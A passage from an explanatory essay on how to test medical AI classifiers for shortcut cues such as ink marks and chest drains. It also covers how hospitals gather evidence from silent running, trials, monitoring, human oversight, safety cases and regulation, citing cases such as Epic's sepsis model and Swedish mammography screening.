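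A mask that follows the lesion's border still reveals the lesion's size and outline, which are proper grounds for a diagnosis. A rectangle of the same size on every image avoids this. Testers also have to run the classifier they are worried about on the masked images, rather than train a new network on them as Tsue and colleagues did with mammograms.

A classifier that still scores well with the lesion covered may be using the surroundings only because the lesion is missing, much as GPT-5 guessed when it had no image. Testers can check this by covering the surroundings and leaving the lesion visible. If the AUC then falls, either the classifier was using the surroundings or the strange-looking mask disrupted it. Repeating the test with several fillings, such as plain grey, blurred skin and another patient's skin, helps distinguish these two explanations.

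A classifier can pass both versions of the test and still rely on a bad cue inside the lesion's area, such as sensor noise, because no rectangle can separate that cue from the tissue.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues, who studied underspecification, sort stress tests into three types.

| Type | What the testers do | Main premise | What counts against the classifier | What a pass leaves open |
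|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Score subgroups of cases separately | 2 | A much lower score in a group that matters | Groups that nobody recorded or that are too small to measure |
| Shifted | Use images from new devices, sites or conditions | 3 | A clear drop from the original score | Untried conditions, and cues that the new conditions share with the old |
| Contrastive | Change one thing in an input and keep the rest | 4 | An irrelevant change alters the answer, or a relevant one does not | Every cue that the testers left alone |

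A stratified test can also group images by the suspected cue, for instance by scoring moles with ink separately from those without. The result is hard to interpret because doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so marked moles would probably cause more false alarms even without the ink. A contrastive test avoids this problem by comparing the classifier's outputs for the same mole with and without ink.

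SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes a contrastive test on teams of language models that decided how urgently emergency patients needed care. Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang built 20 teams by combining five models with four ways of organising their discussion. One version of a case described a 47-year-old man with chest pain, and the other added only the word "Black". The teams rated the Black patient as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and the word made no difference in the other three. A team can behave this way even when its members have passed checks of accuracy and group averages.

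If inserting a word that describes race changes a classifier's output, the cause could be that particular word or any mention of race. The researchers also made copies that said "White", "Hispanic" and "Asian", so the effects of different words can be compared. Image tests need a similar control, because pasting anything into a photograph may disturb a classifier.

### What external validation can miss

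External validation is a shifted test at new hospitals. The support a good result gives premise 3 depends more on the number of hospitals than on the number of patients. Suppose the testers pick three hospitals at random and the classifier does well at all of them. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 63%. Testing another 10,000 patients at those three hospitals would leave the bound unchanged, but testing a total of ten hospitals without a failure would lower it to 26%.

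Testing a classifier at more hospitals won't expose its reliance on a cue that works the same way in all of them. If doctors in every hospital inked the skin beside 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles before photographing them, a classifier that looked only for ink would have a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of 0.70 in each hospital. These consistent results would look reassuring. Chest drains could be such a cue in practice, as could some of the COVID-19 shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues found.

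Testers can check whether a mole classifier relies on ink marks by using images from a clinic that photographs moles before anyone draws on them. More generally, they can choose a test site whose practices differ from those where the training images were taken. But they have to suspect a particular shortcut, such as ink, before they know which difference to look for.

A poor result on external data is also ambiguous. The new hospital may have worse cameras, harder cases or a different definition of the disease, none of which implies that the classifier uses a shortcut. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology*, which examined programs that predict whether two proteins interact, treats a drop in performance on independent data as a reason to investigate. The next step is to form a hypothesis about which cue the model uses and test it by altering the data or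 the model.

### The ink test, step by step

There is good reason to suspect that ink affects a classifier's decisions. It caused more false alarms from a melanoma detector already on sale in Europe. Specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, according to noze's *Melanoma and early detection*, which means about 38 more false alarms for every 100 harmless moles.

To test whether another classifier responds to pen marks, a clinic could photograph each mole, draw beside it with a surgical pen, and photograph it again with the same camera and light. The ink must not touch the mole, or it would hide features the classifier should use. Editing ink into existing photographs would take less work but may leave other traces in the image. The clinic should also photograph some moles twice without ink, because a slight camera movement can change a borderline answer.

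The number of pairs the clinic needs depends on its aim. If it only wants to find out whether ink ever changes an answer, it can use the calculation behind the rule of three. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, it needs 59 pairs if ink changes the answer for 5% of moles, 299 if the rate is 1%, and almost 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

Showing that ink pushes answers in one direction takes a different calculation. Let b be the share of moles whose answer changes from "harmless" to "melanoma" when the ink appears, and c the share that change the other way. With s = b + c and d = b − c, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

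n ≈ (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²

| Changed to "melanoma" (b) | Changed to "harmless" (c) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 20 |
| 7% | 1% | 170 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,350 |

An effect as large as the one in the European detector would show up in about two dozen pairs, but a small effect could easily be missed in a study of several hundred.

Suppose the clinic tests 300 harmless moles and 24 answers change, 21 of them to "melanoma" and 3 to "harmless". The rate of changed answers is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%. If ink had no consistent effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur about once in 3,600 such tests. If only 4 answers change among 300 pairs without ink, camera movement cannot explain most of the 24.

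Since the mole is the same in both photographs, one of the two answers in each changed pair must be wrong. The ink caused 21 false alarms and removed 3, so specificity fell by 6 percentage points (18/300). This counts against premise 4, but it doesn't show that the classifier mainly looks for ink, because 92% of the answers stayed the same.

The clinic should also compare the classifier's scores, because its answers change only when a score crosses the alarm threshold. If ink raised the estimated probability of melanoma from 2% to 8%, the answer would stay the same at a threshold of 9% but might change at a hospital with a lower threshold. The clinic should test melanomas as well as harmless moles, because a classifier that has learned to associate ink with melanoma may miss an unmarked one, and tests on harmless moles cannot reveal that error.

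If the classifier's answer changes in none of the 300 pairs, ink of that colour in that position changes the answer for at most about 1% of such moles. The test does not measure the effect of rulers, and the result applies only to the trained version that the clinic tested.

### Removing a shortcut

A clinic can make some repairs without retraining the classifier, such as cropping ink out of the picture. Developers have to retrain it when the cue can't be cropped out, as with a patient's sex or the texture of a scanner's images.

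The simplest method is rebalancing. Suppose 95% of 1,000 training images follow the link between cue and disease, so that two of the four combinations of cue and disease have 475 images each and the other two have 25 each. Showing the network each rare image 19 times as often as each common image makes the four combinations equally common, so the cue no longer helps predict the disease. But each rare combination still has only 25 different images, and the network may memorise them.

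Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing with methods that change what the network represents. Their "disentangling" methods split the network's internal numbers into one part, z₁, for the disease and another, z₂, for the cue. Training then minimises

classification error + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One version of D, distance correlation, is zero only when the parts are independent. An adversarial method instead trains the network to make the cue unrecognisable from its internal numbers.

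In one task, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the misleading cue was the patient's sex. In the other, they had to detect drusen, small deposits beneath the retina, and the cue was a digital filter that the researchers had applied to some of the scans. The link between cue and disease held in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUC on the ordinary test set and on one in which the link was reversed in 95% of the images.

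| Method | X-rays, ordinary | X-rays, link reversed | Retinas, ordinary | Retinas, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The ordinary retinal test did not reveal the problem, because none of its images had the filter and every method scored 0.99. With the link reversed, the untreated X-ray network did slightly worse than guessing. On the X-rays, rebalancing produced nearly all the improvement, and adding distance correlation made no clear difference. On the retinal images, the combination performed better and varied less across repeated training runs.

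Müller and Berens then tested how much information about the patient's sex remained in z₁. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict sex from z₁ 67% of the time, compared with 54% after the combined method and 50% for guessing. The rebalanced network therefore still encoded sex, although it relied on it much less. The remaining information could become a problem if someone later retrained the last layer on unbalanced data.

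All of these methods, and the reversed test that shows whether they worked, require somebody to know the cue and label it on every training image. Müller and Berens warn that a network may have several shortcuts and switch to another once it loses the first. That is a good reason to repeat the whole set of tests on new images after a repair, not only the test that exposed the original fault.

Real data can contain far fewer examples in which the cue and the class disagree. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five repair methods on five datasets, four of which the researchers cut to 1,000 images. In one version of each, the cue matched the class in 98% of cases, leaving 8 training images and 2 validation images for each rare combination of cue and class. With two validation images, a developer can only measure an accuracy of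 0%, 50% or 100% for that combination, so choosing the best settings for a repair depends largely on luck.

| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Gives more weight in training to the combinations with the most error | The cue labelled on every training and validation image |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a balanced set | Enough labelled images of every combination |
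| P-ClArC | Removes from the internal numbers the direction that represents the cue | The cue labelled on a representative sample |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction | The same |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered images to the training set | Someone who can judge the altered images |

The last method was the most consistently effective. A program changes each image just enough to reverse the classifier's answer, and an expert decides whether the image now shows the other class. If the program has only changed the colour of a healthy tissue image to match images from another hospital, the expert labels it healthy, and it is added to the training set. The expert doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance. In large experiments, a model that doesn't use the shortcut can replace the expert, but a hospital that had such a model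 would have little need to repair its own classifier.

The three methods in the table that use explanations of the classifier, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation, generally did better than the other two. The researchers also tried to obtain the missing cue labels automatically by sorting relevance maps into groups, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with the horse photographs. This approach worked poorly when the cue was complex or the rare combinations were very small, which is also when labelling by hand is hardest.

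The fifth dataset has a natural shortcut. It contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the classifier must sort into resting and growing by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, so a rule that used only size would be right 82% of the time, but it would misclassify all 117 small growing follicles. A test set of a tenth of the images would include only about a dozen of these, too few to measure precisely how well a repair had worked.

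Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, reduce the labelling in another way. They train a "teacher" network on a small set of images carefully chosen to be free of the shortcut. A second network then learns from the full, flawed collection while matching the teacher's outputs layer by layer. In many of their experiments, the second network performed about as well as one trained on clean data. Nobody has to label the shortcut throughout the full collection, but whoever chooses the small set has to recognise which images are free of it.

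### Cues that nobody has tested

Each of these tests and repairs requires that a person or a tool has already identified the cue. Tools that generate altered images can reveal cues that nobody had named. University of Washington MSTP's *New Paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2024) describes an audit by DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues that combined such generative AI with physicians' judgement. The melanoma classifiers they examined used many features that dermatologists trust, such as pigment patterns, but also some that are medically irrelevant.

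These tools work only if the program can draw the change and the expert interprets it correctly. An expert might dismiss a real sign of disease that medicine has not yet recognised, and a repair based on that judgement would train the classifier to ignore the sign.

Developers could try to estimate how many cues they have missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search independently for cues that change a classifier's answers. One finds eight and the other six, and four are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's cues, which suggests that it finds about half of all cues. The total would then be about twelve, of which the teams have found ten. But this assumes that every cue is equally easy to find. A faint sensor pattern that neither team's tools can reproduce cannot appear on either list, so the estimate of two missing cues does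 not include it.

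## Evidence from use and the safety case

Tests before deployment cannot cover cues and conditions that nobody has thought of, and they don't show what doctors will do with a classifier's answers. Hospitals can learn these things only by using the classifier, which exposes people to its mistakes. A careful hospital therefore starts by using it in a way that prevents wrong answers from harming anyone, and relies on it more as the evidence builds up.

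### Silent running and the sepsis model

In silent running, a hospital runs a classifier on live cases, hides its answers from staff and later compares them with what happened to the patients. This tests premise 3 of the argument from a test score to trust (that the conditions of use resemble the test) on the hospital's own machines and patients, including the blurred images that a tidy test set leaves out. Because nobody acts on the answers, they cannot change the outcomes that researchers compare them with. Developers of driverless cars similarly run new software in the background while a person drives. This has the same weakness as an open-loop test, because the software never encounters the results of its own steering.

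One widely used program shows what can happen when hospitals rely on a developer's figures. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis warning program released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals. The program uses patients' records, not images, and gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The program raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct. In 660 of the 843 cases it caught, the patients received antibiotics in time anyway, so it could have improved the timing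 for at most 183 patients.

Epic's calculation was correct, but it defined sepsis differently from the Michigan team, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a doctor responded, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the health authorities and excluded any score that came after a doctor had responded. Epic's figure therefore measured how well the program predicted something doctors had already noticed, which violates premise 2 (that the errors counted are the errors that matter). The program also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions relied partly on doctors' existing suspicions, much as the horse Hans relied on cues from his questioners.

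Results at other hospitals were similar on average but varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside studies covering more than 900,000 cases and obtained an AUC of 0.65. Individual results have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. Because results vary so much, another hospital can't tell from Epic's figure or Michigan's how well the program will work there.

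Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version everywhere. The hospitals could compare the two because they kept the old version running in the background without alerts after switching to the new one. The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it intended. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis.

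Staff could see the new version's alerts, which may have inflated its measured accuracy. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Testing both versions without showing staff the alerts would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts, and a hospital can run such a clean comparison only before it starts to rely on the program. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

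### The retinal system in Thai clinics

Silent running does not involve the people who will work with the classifier. Google had a neural network that detected diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. The network was expected to give an answer in ten minutes.

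For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics that used the system. The developers had set it to reject poor photographs, which protects its accuracy on the rest. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Staff told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delay, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

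An accuracy figure for accepted photographs leaves all of this out. Suppose the network catches 90% of the ill patients whose pictures it accepts, rejects 21% of pictures whether or not the patient is ill, and half the rejected patients never reach the specialist. Assume too that the specialist misses nobody. The screening programme then catches

0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.50 = 82%

of ill patients. The missing eight points come from lighting, travel and time off work, and a better network would not recover them unless it could also read poor photographs.

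The system later did well in a prospective study, in which researchers decide how they will measure success and then follow patients as they arrive. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The network caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, and the specialists who checked every image as a precaution caught 84.8%. Both had a specificity of about 95%. This is good evidence for premises 1 to 3 in those clinics, but the study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether screening by the network saved anyone's sight.

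Evidence from one company's classifier does not show that other companies' products work. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several retinal classifiers for use in Indian public clinics and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial measures what happens to patients when people act on a classifier's answers. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the classifier, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and compare the results. A trial could have exposed the danger in the asthma model even if nobody had read its rules, because patients sent home without intensive care would have died more often.

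The largest such test of an image classifier so far involved about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them find suspicious areas. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which a screening fails to detect and which are diagnosed before the next one.

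| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common, so the fall was not statistically significant. The trial was designed only to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that goal.

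The rise in detection was statistically significant. The rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that about 82 interval cancers turned up afterwards with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found nearly 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Some of the other extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught, and some may be so slow-growing that they would never have harmed the woman. The gain in detection appeared among invasive cancers and not among in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. This is some evidence against the second possibility. Gommers and colleagues do not report deaths.

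The trial supports using this system in a screening programme like Sweden's, where at least one radiologist reads every mammogram. It does not support letting the system read mammograms alone or using it on women who already have symptoms. The evidence is weaker for countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because the comparison would be different.

These results do not show which features the system uses. If part of its success came from a marker that all Swedish clinics use in the same way, the benefit to Swedish women would still be real, but it might disappear in another country. The trial makes premise 4 (that a high-scoring classifier must be using sound cues) unnecessary for the setting it covered. A hospital elsewhere that wanted to rely on the result would need some other reason to think that the system's cues still work there.

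### Staged release and a rule for withdrawal

Scanners, patients and diseases keep changing after even a large trial ends. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a classifier that recognises COVID-19 by its symptoms and fails once the virus mutates and the symptoms change. Two precautions limit the harm from such changes.

A developer can limit the harm from an undetected fault by releasing the classifier in stages. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 1,000. If the developer begins with 3,000 patients, the fault will harm about three of them, and by the rule of three there is a 95% chance that it will harm at least one, giving someone the opportunity to notice it. If the developer releases the classifier everywhere at once and it is used on 500,000 patients before anyone investigates, the fault will harm about 500.

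The second is to keep measuring after release. Google's retinal system has screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. About once a quarter, the company and its partners drew around 400 images at random from all its users and had three ophthalmologists grade each one. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,537 of these images from Google's largest partner. The system's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%. It rated the severe cases it missed as moderate, which also leads to a referral, so it sent every patient with severe disease in this sample to a doctor.

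That perfect record covers 146 patients, so by the rule of three up to 2% of severe cases could still go without a referral. Brant and colleagues also counted only images on which all three graders agreed, which may have excluded some of the hardest ones. The system could not grade 20.9% of images overall and 32.5% of those from patients over 60, a problem nurses had also met in Thailand.

Small samples also make a sudden decline hard to detect. A sample of 400 images contains about 13 severe cases. If the system's sensitivity fell to 80%, it would still miss at most one of the 13 in nearly a quarter of such samples.

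Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on a bad result, so the hospital should decide in advance what result will make it switch the classifier off. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of collapsed lungs when working properly, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 15%.

| Confirmed cases per quarter | Suspend the classifier after | Chance of suspending it needlessly | Chance of catching a rise to 15% |
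|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 misses | 1.6% | 35% |
| 100 | 11 misses | 1.1% | 90% |

A small hospital would need to pool its results with other hospitals or wait longer for an answer. Somebody also has to check for misses among the patients the classifier cleared, because a hospital that follows up only the alarms will find false alarms but not missed cases.

Withdrawal need not be total. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, it left them on city streets.

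### Whether a human overseer makes up for a flawed classifier

Hospitals and regulators often count on a doctor to catch a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier errs in 5% of cases, a doctor errs in 20%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. But the doctor usually sees the classifier's answer, and then their errors are not independent.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

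| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the example above, inexperienced readers like these would miss about 80% of the classifier's errors. The reader and the classifier would then both be wrong in 4% of cases instead of 1%. Doctors would see wrong suggestions less often in practice than in the experiment, since few products on sale are wrong 30% of the time, but the drop in accuracy when a suggestion is wrong is just as worrying.

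In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors misled by an AI system could learn from their patients' results. They ran two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each a new drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

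| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with / without the drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "High" / "low" patients whom physicians treated | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100) for "high" / "low" patients | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the wrong labels deprived many patients of a drug that worked. At these treatment rates, about 65% of patients labelled "high" would recover, compared with 48% of those labelled "low", only because more of the "high" group got the drug. A physician who compared the two groups without accounting for treatment would conclude that the AI system was right.

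The physicians did not have that excuse in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were given the drug. They still rated the useless drug as fairly effective, and as more effective for patients with the favourable label. They had treated so many of those patients that, on average, they saw only six or seven go without the drug. Only in the first experiment did the researchers ask physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither made a detectable difference to whom they treated.

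The task was artificial. These physicians had no scans, no medical history and no experience of the disease, so trusting the label at first was reasonable. Nobody had told them whether the system had passed any tests. No group received the same labels from a human source, so the experiments do not show that AI labels are especially persuasive. Still, feedback alone did not correct the mistake, even after 60 patients.

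Training and warnings partly protect people from an AI system's wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to family doctors, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Its wrong answers influenced people with clinical training much less than others, but still influenced them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers sorted samples of cells with an AI system's advice. On the type of sample where the advice was wrong, the error rate was 29% among people told nothing about the system's accuracy, 20% among those told it was "80% correct", and 13% among those told it was "20% wrong", although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

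Malpractice law, however, may discourage doctors from overriding AI systems. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that a doctor who does so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

Human oversight still has value. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with the system than without it. But the experiments show that we can't assume the overseer's errors are independent of the classifier's. A hospital can make them more independent by having doctors record their own opinion before they see the classifier's, though this takes up some of the time the classifier was meant to save. The hospital should then measure how often the doctors catch the classifier's mistakes, and use that figure instead of their accuracy when working alone.

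### What a safety case contains

By this stage a hospital may have a test score, subgroup results, a silent run, stress tests and perhaps a trial, each of which answers a different question. A safety case puts them together as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It has four parts:

- claims, which state what has to be true, starting with one overall claim and dividing it into narrower ones
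- an argument, which explains why the narrower claims together establish the overall one
- evidence for each of the narrower claims
- known doubts, which are the reasons why a claim might be false in spite of the evidence

The main danger of a safety case is that people who want approval will collect only the evidence that supports it. Writing down the doubts guards against this. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that its safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

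Doubts also add up. If an overall claim depends on four narrower claims and the hospital is 95% confident of each, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% doubts may not overlap. More evidence for a claim that is already well supported does little to raise that figure, so the hospital should focus on the weakest claim.

### A safety case for X-ray triage

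Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and move suspicious films to the front of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists will still read every film. The overall claim is that patients with a collapsed lung, including those not yet treated, will not wait longer for a diagnosis than they do now. The figures below are invented.

| Premise | Claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
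|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The score is close to the true error rate, which is low enough | The classifier misses at most 7% of collapsed lungs under test conditions | It missed 12 of 300 in a test set that the developers had never used | Some labels may be wrong |
| 2. The errors counted are the ones that matter | It finds patients without a chest drain, who need a diagnosis most | It missed 7 of the 100 such patients in the test; a staged trial compares waiting times with and without it | The 100 may include few small collapses |
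| 3. Conditions of use resemble the test | It works as well in this hospital | External validation at other hospitals; three months of silent running here, with bedside films scored separately | The hospital may buy new scanners |
| 4. The cues are sound | Its answers do not depend on drains, side markers or the type of machine | Stress tests that change each of these alone; saliency maps, used only to suggest further cues to test | Cues that nobody has tested |
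| 5. All this is enough for trust | A failure of the first four claims would do limited harm | Radiologists read every film within five hours; monthly checks and a rule for suspending the classifier | Radiologists may hurry over films that the classifier ranks low |

Premise 5 of the original argument held that reliable outputs and sound cues together are enough for trust. No test can show that every cue is sound, so in the last row the hospital instead asks what would happen if a cue were unsound.

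A short calculation answers that question. Suppose films now wait four hours on average. With the classifier, a film at the front of the queue waits half an hour, while the others wait five hours because flagged films overtake them. If the classifier catches a share s of a group of patients with collapsed lungs, their average wait is

0.5s + 5(1 − s) hours

This is less than four hours whenever s is above about 22%. In the test, the classifier found 93 of the 100 patients without a drain, and the lower end of the 95% interval is about 86%. The classifier could therefore get much worse on a new scanner before these patients were worse off on average than they are today, although each patient it misses would wait an hour longer.

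The same formula shows why the hospital has to score the classifier separately on untreated patients. Suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, and a classifier that looks mainly for drains catches 95% of those patients but only 15% of the untreated ones, who have no drain. The average wait for all patients with a collapsed lung falls from four hours to about an hour and a half, which would make the classifier look successful in a report on average waiting times. But the untreated patients now wait 4.3 hours, longer than before.

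The safety case holds only for sorting the queue. If the hospital later let the classifier clear films that no radiologist would read, a missed patient would go home undiagnosed instead of waiting an extra hour. The evidence in the first four rows would be the same, but the last row would be empty, and a miss rate of 7% would probably be far too high.

### What the rules require beyond accuracy

Early approvals of medical AI relied heavily on accuracy. In April 2018, IDx-DR, another program that detects diabetic retinopathy, became the first diagnostic AI in its field that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to work without a specialist. The FDA set benchmarks of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for the program's main trial. In 900 people at ten clinics, the program achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*.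 Two years later, MIT Technology Review observed that neither American nor European rules explicitly required an AI system to improve outcomes for patients.

The FDA has since asked for more, in final guidance on planning later changes to AI-enabled devices (December 2024) and draft guidance covering the devices' whole life, from design to use (January 2025). Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems. The main documents for vehicles are the standards ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, from the International Organization for Standardization, and UL 4600, from the American standards body UL.

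| Document | What it asks for beyond accuracy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Results for subgroups of patients, an account of where the data came from, clear information for users, and plans for monitoring where they are needed | Recommendations |
| FDA guidance on changes, 2024 | A list of planned changes to the device and the tests that each must pass | Recommendations |
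| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Consistent performance throughout the system's life, resilience to errors and faults, and protection against tampering | Binding once it applies |
| ISO 21448, 2022 | A search for situations in which a system that works as designed is still dangerous | Voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it |
| ISO/PAS 8800, 2024 | Safety requirements for AI components and their data, with an argument that the components meet them | The same |
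| UL 4600, 2020 | A full safety case, with measures that reveal when one of its claims fails in use | The same |

Article 15 did not yet bind makers of medical devices in December 2026. The Act as passed in 2024 was due to cover AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028. Article 15 also does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle-approval law. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to help those people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Given the experiments with physicians, making people aware of this tendency may not be enough to prevent it.

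None of these documents requires a developer to identify a classifier's whole decision strategy, and none makes a randomised trial a general condition of approval. The documents that call for subgroup results and monitoring mostly strengthen premises 2 and 3. ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing the problem of unsound cues, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut is behaving as its training shaped it to and has not malfunctioned. Much of what went wrong in the Tempe crash also happened without a malfunction.

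UL 4600 requires the most complete argument but does not specify how safe a vehicle must be. The company has to propose a threshold and defend it, and the standard requires an independent assessor to check the reasoning. The company and, where the law gives it a role, the regulator then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
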